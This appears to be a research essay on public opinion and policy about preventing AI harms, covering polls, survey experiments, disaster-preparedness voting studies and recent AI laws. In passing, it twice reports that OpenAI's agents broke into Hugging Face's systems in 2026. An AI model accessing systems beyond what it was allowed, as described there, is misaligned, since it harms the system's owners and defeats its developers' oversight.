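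The researchers would randomly assign people to read either a story about one victim or a statistical version with the same facts and probability of harm. They would record donations before asking about feelings, because Moche and colleagues found that people offered more when they had rated their emotions first. A third group could read no story, to test whether either version works better than a plain request.

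The sample would need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people required in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 to compare two stories. Ward had 1,794 people in total, and the Save the Children experiment had 121. Testing whether a named victim helps more with a present harm than with a future catastrophe would take four groups and about 12,500 people, if the difference between the two effects were also 0.10. A $5 stake for each person would cost about $63,000 in total, plus recruitment.

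Researchers could follow this with a trial on an AI safety organisation's mailing list, where people would be giving their own money, and check whether donors gave again some months later. Researchers would learn little from either trial about how a foundation or a finance ministry decides, since those funders compare projects and answer to other people. To study those decisions, they could put the same pair of descriptions into real grant applications, with the funder's consent, and see whether reviewers' scores differed.

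## What the public says about present and future AI harms

Most Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026 that AI worried them, but estimates of how many feared extinction varied widely. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC report reprinted by The Pulse of NH.

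The second poll found about half as much public fear as the first, taken a fortnight earlier, because the two used different questions and counted different answers. A third poll helps to show this. The news outlet Politico commissioned it from Public First, a London research firm unconnected with the American political network of the same name, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | Milder worry |
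|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First (2,064 adults) | 13–15 September | Whether AI will destroy humanity | 37%: almost certain (17%) or a significant risk (20%) | 26%: a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38%: very concerned | 35%: somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (2,545 adults) | 9–13 October | Risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 33%: high risk | not given |

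In the three polls, between 33% and 38% of respondents gave the strongest answer. The headline figures of 63% and 73% also include people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat". So about a third of Americans seem very worried about extinction, and roughly another third are worried to some degree.

Even the strongest answers are hard to interpret. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could call that risk low, or high because of what is at stake. Some of the 17% who said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may only have wanted to express their dislike of AI.

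### Misuse, hacking and jobs

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order among 2,051 adults surveyed on 16–18 September, although most of them worried about both. People also feared misuse before the events of 2026. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

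Quinnipiac's 52% doesn't show that the public wants to deal with present harms first, because misuse of AI could also cause a catastrophe, for example if a terrorist used it to design a pathogen. Much preventive work, including Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, aims to stop this kind of misuse.

The ABC poll compares present and future harms more directly. The share of people who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for greater inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%. Voters had similar everyday worries in the spring. In a Fox News poll, 63% said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

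These leading worries are also mostly about diffuse risks, so the public has little trouble caring about statistical victims. Extinction probably differs from these worries in the ABC poll because people find it less likely.

People also see more danger to society than to themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports a wider gap from a Quinnipiac poll in March, when 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities but only 30% feared for their own job. A small change of wording can also produce a gap. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky "for society", but only 34.7% for "the average American". Someone who thinks the danger falls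 mainly on other people has less reason to pay for protection or join a campaign, so figures about society probably overstate how much people feel they have at stake.

### Whether worry is growing

Poll questions repeated over time show different trends in public concern about AI. Quinnipiac recorded the largest change. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, as HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported, and was 53% in September. The Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no change over a similar period when it asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, a difference small enough to be chance.

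Over a longer period, opinion has shifted more clearly towards concern about AI's risks. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) describes a poll that asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as job losses and abuse of data. The share choosing the statement about risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The rise may not have been steady, since Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years before becoming less favourable in 2026.

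General opinion apparently changed little after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for daily life was no higher in September than in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance.

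The trend in fear of extinction is less clear. In May 2023, 61% of more than 4,400 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but it comes from a different pollster that asked about concern, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Fear of extinction was already widespread in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, but these polls don't show whether it has grown since.

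### Rating a risk and ranking it

The ABC poll had people rate each of five risks separately. The "high risk" shares add up to 287%, so the average respondent put nearly three of the five in that top category. If each person could have named only one risk, extinction might have received a third of the votes or almost none.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a similar example from AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said the US government should make it an extremely or very important priority to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same about protecting workers. Those answers show that both aims are popular, but not which one people would cut first from a budget.

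The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement makes agreement easy in the same way, because it calls extinction risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how several groups responded to its exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of a sample of US voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of a sample of Harvard undergraduates did. At a public talk by Soares in 2026 about the danger of advanced AI, agreement was 93% before he spoke and 96% afterwards. The 89 respondents at the talk had chosen to attend, so their views are a poor guide to anyone else's.

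Rankings that compare AI with other subjects are more informative. Chapman University's annual survey of fears, conducted in spring 2026, ranked AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Both ranked above climate change but below corrupt government officials, who top the list year after year. But people may fear something without thinking that government should spend money on it.

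The answers a poll offers also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue without one. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slower pace if the poll had offered it.

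Poll results contrast even more sharply on competition with other countries, and supporters and opponents of regulation could each accurately quote one of them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. CBS found in the same month that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China.

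### Whether doomsday warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Polls like these can't test that claim because it is about a trade-off. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

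Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

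The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of doomsday headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
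| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are positive. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant.

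The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the third experiment. The figures published for that experiment imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is still possible, though it would be only a modest drawback for a campaign.

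Participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, as in the ABC poll. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although they were asked to assume that each harm had happened. The ten-point scale may partly explain this. Someone who gives mass unemployment an eight cannot rate human extinction a thousand times worse. Scope insensitivity would produce the same pattern.

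The experiments show only that reading a handful of frightening headlines doesn't make people noticeably less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses immediately afterwards. Months of such coverage might have a different effect. Also, because the main outcomes were ratings, participants could raise their concern about one harm without lowering it for another.

Lawmakers and funders have limited time and money, so they don't have that freedom. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether institutions are distracted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

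Institutions' actions in 2023, when warnings of extinction began to attract wide coverage, are mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. But three of the four roundtables on risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Nobody knows what the agenda or the grants would have been without the warnings. There is little evidence that talk of catastrophe turns voters against work on present harms, but it remains plausible that it changes what ministries and foundations work on.

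### What people would give up for safety

Large majorities support regulation. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* gives nearly the same overall figure, 68%, for the summer. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

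That last clause is a weak test of what people would give up for safety, because most of them don't see a slowdown as a loss. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% said slowing it down would be a good thing. A better test would ask whether people would still support safety rules that came with a cost they would notice, such as higher taxes.

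Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports the closest question about a preventive body. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation, asked 1,228 people whether Congress should formally authorise the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Support was 56% overall, 63% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans, and many people in both parties were unsure. In the same poll, 73% supported requiring safety measures and government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Support for the institute may have been lower because people knew less about it. Authorising it wouldn't commit taxpayers to a particular sum, and none of these questions measures what anyone would pay for safety research.

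The corrected version of Jones's short formula came to about $56 billion a year for the United States, or roughly $165 per person. A pollster could ask one group of respondents whether they would accept an extra $165 a year in tax to halve a 1% chance of catastrophe, and another group whether they would accept it to cut that chance by a tenth. If both groups gave the same answer, the poll would show that people like the idea of safety, but it would show little about how much they value a given reduction in risk.

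Nearly all these polls are also American. Hoes and Gilardi had 1,500 British participants, but a British sample is not enough to draw conclusions about the rest of the world, where people may trust regulators more or have less at stake in the AI industry.

### Why people want government to reduce some risks first

During Donald Trump's first term, years before ChatGPT, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied how Americans would spend public money on risks. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, he asks why voters want so much spent on terrorism, which kills few Americans, and so little on some much deadlier problems. He argues that voters judge the danger quite well but care more about other things, contrary to the usual explanation that they misjudge it.

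His survey covered 100 life-threatening risks, including all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and some possible catastrophes, artificial intelligence among them. Each of the 3,000 respondents answered four of nine questions, comparing 15 random pairs of risks on each. The questions included which risk the federal government should spend more to reduce, which had killed more people, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the government had more responsibility to reduce. A risk's score on a question is the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it. Cancer scored 0.88 on spending, so respondents chose it in 88% of its comparisons.

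This design avoids the problem with the ABC ratings because nobody can put every risk first. It is still a ranking, and respondents didn't divide up a budget. Friedman also asked a second version of the spending question, about who should get an extra $1 billion, and the results were almost identical (a correlation of 0.95).

Respondents generally knew which risks were deadlier. They picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But when Friedman used the other scores to predict the spending score, harm had a weight of only 0.11 (not quite significant, p = 0.07), compared with 0.41 for unfairness to victims and 0.34 for government responsibility. Respondents ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and third for spending.

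Friedman's result limits how much the identifiable victim effect could explain. All 100 risks had only statistical victims when people answered, yet the scores for spending ranged from 0.88 for cancer to 0.10 for extraterrestrials. In a follow-up survey, people tended to call a risk unfair if victims couldn't control their exposure, if someone inflicted it deliberately, or if it caused great suffering, all of which can be true of a risk without identified victims.

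Artificial intelligence ranked 88th of the 100 risks for spending and 86th for the extra $1 billion. Respondents ranked it 95th for harm, which was reasonable because the question was about the previous year. But they also ranked it 97th for the harm it could do in an especially disastrous year, below bicycle accidents. Biological terrorism, which had also killed hardly anyone, ranked 14th for spending.

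| | AI | Biological terrorism | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the gap in spending scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair to victims | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Government's responsibility | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Likely to get worse | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Harm in the past year | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.42, which equals the gap between the two spending scores (0.68 and 0.26). The exact match is partly luck, because the sum leaves out several smaller terms in Friedman's model. But unfairness and responsibility clearly account for most of the gap, and harm for almost none of it.

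The comparison also shows that a risk's ranking can depend heavily on its name. Many people who work on AI safety worry that AI will help terrorists make a pathogen or help hackers attack power stations. In Friedman's list, the first danger would fall under biological terrorism, ranked 14th, and the second under cyberattacks, ranked 17th. A programme against AI-assisted attacks might therefore have been popular with the same people who put "artificial intelligence" near the bottom. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that people worry more about human misuse, since an attack has a culprit and governments have always had a duty to stop attackers.

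The rankings are surely out of date. People who now see a high risk of AI hacking and mass unemployment would hardly rank AI below bicycle accidents for potential harm. Friedman's account of how people set priorities may have held up better, but its weights are correlations, and he acknowledges that people might call a risk unfair to justify spending they already wanted for some other reason. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between respondents, a risk's potential for disaster did help predict how much people wanted to spend on it, which is more encouraging for people worried about rare catastrophes.

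Friedman's evidence that voters are well informed also applies mainly to dangers with a death toll. Most people know someone who has had cancer or a car accident, and doctors tell them about many other risks. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so voters who judge the risk of diabetes accurately could still badly overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. And because Friedman's respondents only compared risks, they could have known that cancer kills more people than tornadoes without knowing how many more. The survey therefore can't rule out the numbness to scale that Slovic describes.

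If the weights are even roughly right, a campaign that only persuades people that AI is more harmful will do little to raise its priority for spending. Raising AI's harm score from 0.17 to cancer's 0.86 would add only about 0.08 to its spending score. Raising its unfairness and responsibility scores to those of biological terrorism would add about 0.34, enough to lift it from 88th to somewhere in the thirties. Supporters of preventive work can appeal to unfairness and responsibility, since nobody outside a few companies agreed to run the risk and no individual can avoid it by being careful.

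## How voters and lawmakers treat prevention

Elections show what voters reward a government for, beyond what they say they want in polls. AI is too new to have much of an electoral record. Natural disasters have a long one, because the US government has for decades funded both preparedness (spending before a disaster to reduce its damage) and relief (spending afterwards to help those hit).

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

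Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with votes for the president's party in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used a Census Bureau database that recorded the county and programme for each federal payment, and classified the programmes as relief or preparedness based on their descriptions. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and money to clear debris. Preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

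Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed as spending there changed, adjusting for nationwide swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. Simply comparing counties would have been misleading, because places that suffer many disasters differ from others in many ways, and counties that had supported the president's party received more relief.

They estimated that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of the same increase in preparedness spending was slightly negative, with a margin of error that allows for a gain of at most about 0.1 points.

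Votes depended on who received disaster spending. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris didn't. Although Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, their tests suggest that impatience isn't why voters fail to reward preparedness. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, and preparedness projects earned no votes even when they were large or began and ended within one presidential term.

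That result fits better with voters rewarding the government for payments than for helping victims in general, since clearing a wrecked town also helps victims. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward a government for paying them to raise their houses above flood level. AI safety research pays households nothing, so it is more like a flood wall than a crop payment, and funding it would probably win a president few votes.

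Federal spending shifted as these incentives would predict. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election, but 5 cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to critics who, after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, focused on failures to help victims.

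FEMA's Project Impact, a disaster preparedness programme, may have won votes for the Democrats. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to plan for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote held up 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. The programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

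### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country loses by spending so little on preparedness. They compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, again looking at changes within counties. A 1% increase in spending went with a 0.105% fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so:

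Extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Damage avoided: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

Saving per dollar: $49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

This is the saving in a single four-year cycle, but a flood wall goes on working. Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection wears out by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over four years those rates compound to 26% and 17%, so the value of all future savings is:

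$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The figure is very uncertain, as the standard error of the 0.105% estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The calculation also applies the fall in damage to the whole country, but only 35% of the county-election observations had any preparedness spending. A 1% increase would add nothing in the rest, so the true average could be lower. The figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra note that the best project still unfunded would probably save less.

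Other estimates fall in the same range. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13. Even a return of $3 per dollar would make preparedness a good investment, yet voters failed to reward it. These figures don't apply to AI, because researchers calculated them from thousands of storms, floods and fires, and there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes.

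### What people choose when someone asks

People's stated preferences are more favourable to prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that this is less than half. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) treat the same number as a sign of support, because it far exceeds the share the government spends on preparedness, which was about 6% on Healy and Malhotra's figures. Both readings may make too much of the number, since someone with no opinion might well split the money about evenly.

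Bechtel and Mannino told another group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness an average of $49.7 million, compared with $44.4 million in the group that received no information. (The increase is $6 million in the paper's text but $5.25 million in its table.) The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, so ignorance of the benefits seems to explain some of the resistance in both parties. But the informed group still gave about half the budget to relief.

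In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents about a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support, converted to a scale with a maximum of 100, fell from 67.6 at the lowest price to 64.6 at the middle one and 62.9 at the highest. Raising the price sevenfold reduced support by less than five points. Most people liked the dam, but we can learn little from their answers about how much they would pay for it. Polls about AI safety could have the same weakness.

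Respondents whose households had suffered a disaster were not clearly more willing to invest in preparedness, and neither were people in counties with high recorded damage. Patience was a better predictor. The most patient third gave preparedness about two percentage points more of the budget than the least patient third, and their support for the dam was nearly seven points higher. These results offer little support for the expectation, held by some people who worry about AI, that a serious accident will convert the public to prevention.

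The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators misjudge their voters. The brief summarises *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) with state legislators and members of the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents who learned what their state spent on each wanted, on average, about six times as much spent on both. This is weak evidence of priorities because nobody had to give anything up, and relief would still get more money than preparedness, by the same ratio, if both budgets were multiplied by six.

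The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said attentive voters' wishes would influence them less on preparedness than on relief. If so, voters who want prevention have less influence than voters who want relief, even when they follow the issue closely.

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Before defining either term, the researchers asked what came to mind about spending on disasters. Prevention was mentioned by 30% and relief by 33%, which suggests that many people had thought about prevention before the survey. Arguments for relief reduced support for prioritising prevention from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from zero to one, but arguments for prevention reduced support for relief by nearly as much.

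They also asked each respondent to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election: one who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, one who had done the same for relief, and one who had declined to do each. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. This is almost the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

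### Why surveys and elections can disagree

Voters can only reward spending they know about. The survey told every respondent what the governor had done, but in a real election few people know that their county has widened a drainage channel, while disaster relief is covered on television. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test it properly because they had no data on news coverage. They found that large projects earned no votes, which counts slightly against the explanation because more people should have noticed those projects.

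The two methods also measure different things. A survey counts mild preferences, while an election can be decided by the few people who choose a candidate because of the issue, as in the example of compulsory safety tests. A farmer who has received a cheque for a lost crop is more likely to let the issue decide their vote than a farmer behind a flood wall that hasn't yet held back a flood. Healy and Malhotra's results and those of the governor experiment could therefore both be right.

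The survey's wording may also have favored prevention. Respondents read that disaster prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". Read literally, this assumes the spending will work. Real voters have to judge whether it will, which is much harder for AI research than for a dam.

Referendums are useful evidence because people cast real votes on a single measure and don't have to know what an incumbent did. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with natural disaster prevention. Eleven were general election referendums that legislatures had put to the voters, who approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate to 73%. Voters are therefore probably about as willing to pay for prevention as for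 other things legislatures ask them to approve.

One of the measures, California's Proposition 1E, provided $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006. It passed with 64% of the vote, about two weeks after a poll put support at 60% among people with an opinion. Experts had warned about the state's levees since at least January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument. The measure won a majority even in Orange County, which would receive little of the direct benefit.

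Public interest in prevention may fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller. Healy and Malhotra still take the drop as evidence that even Katrina raised interest only temporarily.

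The study used imaginary candidates and real votes on ballot measures, although Georgia Tech's summary describes Americans as voting for candidates who put prevention first. In that summary, co-author Nicholas Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. Proposition 1E nearly met those conditions. A federal budget for AI research would be much harder for voters to see, because it would be a small item in a bill covering thousands of others.

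### When sensible voters punish prevention

Even well-informed voters who want prevention might vote against politicians who provide it. Gailmard and Patty (2019) reach this conclusion in *Preventing Prevention*, using a mathematical model of elections in which voters are fully rational but can't see politicians' motives. In the model, voters know they would be better off if incumbents spent more on disaster prevention. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more.

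An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 politicians are dishonest and would use a prevention budget to enrich their friends. Voters can't check the spending, because a disaster may not come for years. The dishonest politicians would profit immediately from a large prevention programme, so 180 of them propose one. Only 80 of the 800 honest politicians do.

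| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a large programme | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| Don't propose one | 720 | 20 | 3% |

A voter who sees a politician propose a large programme should conclude that the politician is probably dishonest, and may sensibly vote for someone else. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs therefore avoid such proposals, which keeps voters' suspicion justified. This pattern persists even though everyone would be better off if honest politicians spent more.

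Relief doesn't create the same suspicion, because everybody can see the flood and the recipients know whether the money arrived. In the model, voters already know that prevention is underfunded, so telling them that disasters are dangerous wouldn't help. They would need a way to distinguish a useful programme from a corrupt one.

The survey evidence suggests people are less suspicious than this. Gilens and colleagues' respondents rated the risk of corruption as only a fair to good reason to prefer relief, and they rewarded the governor who spent more on prevention. But the governor was imaginary, and respondents had little reason to wonder about his motives. Healy and Malhotra found no clear punishment for preparedness spending. That doesn't refute the model either, because politicians who expect punishment will avoid spending that would provoke it.

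AI safety seems likely to attract this kind of distrust. Few voters could tell whether a grant for alignment research had reduced a risk or merely subsidised a favoured laboratory, and Blomquist and colleagues' warning about safety-washing suggests that even specialists may struggle to tell. A law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices is less of a problem, because it gives politicians little public money to spend.

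### AI laws with and without a named victim

Legislatures have passed some AI laws after an identified victim was harmed and others to guard against disasters that haven't happened. If lawmakers needed an identified victim before they would act, the second kind should be rare or slow to pass. This comparison covers two laws with well-known victims and three bills on catastrophic risk.

| Measure | Trigger | Time to decision | Does it require or fund prevention? |
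|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States; signed May 2025 | A classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, in October 2023 | 19 months | Requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and makes publishing them without consent a crime |
| SB 243, California; signed October 2025 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long use of a companion chatbot | 20 months | Requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
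| SB 1047, California; vetoed September 2024 | No incident; introduced February 2024 | 8 months | Would have required safety plans, a way to shut models down and outside audits |
| SB 53, California; signed September 2025 | No incident; followed the veto of SB 1047 | 12 months after the veto | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York; signed December 2025 | No incident; introduced March 2025 | 9 months | Requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents |

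The laws with named victims didn't clearly pass faster. California took about 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, almost exactly as long as from Sewell Setzer's death to the signing of SB 243. New York was quicker, without any victim. These comparisons depend on the starting date, however, and nobody can date the moment when legislators began to worry about catastrophe as precisely as an incident. Measured from October 2024, when Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, SB 243 took only a year.

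How much a bill demands of companies seems to affect its chances at least as much as whether its supporters can point to a victim. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed the milder SB 53. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots, even though grieving parents had campaigned for tougher rules. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

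None of the laws that passed sets aside money for safety research. SB 53 does start planning for a public computing cluster, but the laws mostly require companies to act at their own expense. They are therefore a poor test of whether legislators will spend taxpayers' money on prevention, and comparing them directly with Healy and Malhotra's levees would be misleading. The laws also differ in how much prevention they require. The Take It Down Act mostly limits harm after someone has published an image, though the threat of prosecution may deter some people. SB 243 aims to stop conversations with a chatbot from ending in a death, so it is meant to protect statistical victims, even though the case of a named victim helped get it passed.

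The comparison can't show that a named victim causes a law to pass or makes it stronger. Five measures are too few, and the two with victims are well known partly because they succeeded. Most cases in which AI products harm people never lead to a law, and a fair test would have to include them. Campaigners also look for sympathetic victims once they have a bill to promote, so a law linked to a victim might have passed anyway.

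The bills also differ in other ways that could explain their different outcomes. Almost nobody defends fake nude images of teenagers, whereas developers warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation. A stronger study would follow every AI bill introduced in the 50 states, record before any vote whether it had a named victim, and compare bills that would cost companies similar amounts. Even then, bills with victims might pass more often because legislators chose easier subjects for them.

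### A visible incident with no individual victim

A visible event usually comes with a sympathetic victim, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 helps to separate the two. Anyone could see that AI agents had done something their developer should have prevented, but the victim was a company, so no family could describe a loss to a committee.

General opinion of AI barely changed after the break-in. Healy and Malhotra's evidence from Katrina suggests that even a much larger reaction might not have lasted.

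Six technology companies made a self-regulation pact at the White House in late September, but no court can enforce it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create legal duties and penalties, and both passed without any comparable incident. These cases suggest that lawmakers can pass a binding law without a visible incident, and that an incident doesn't always produce one quickly.

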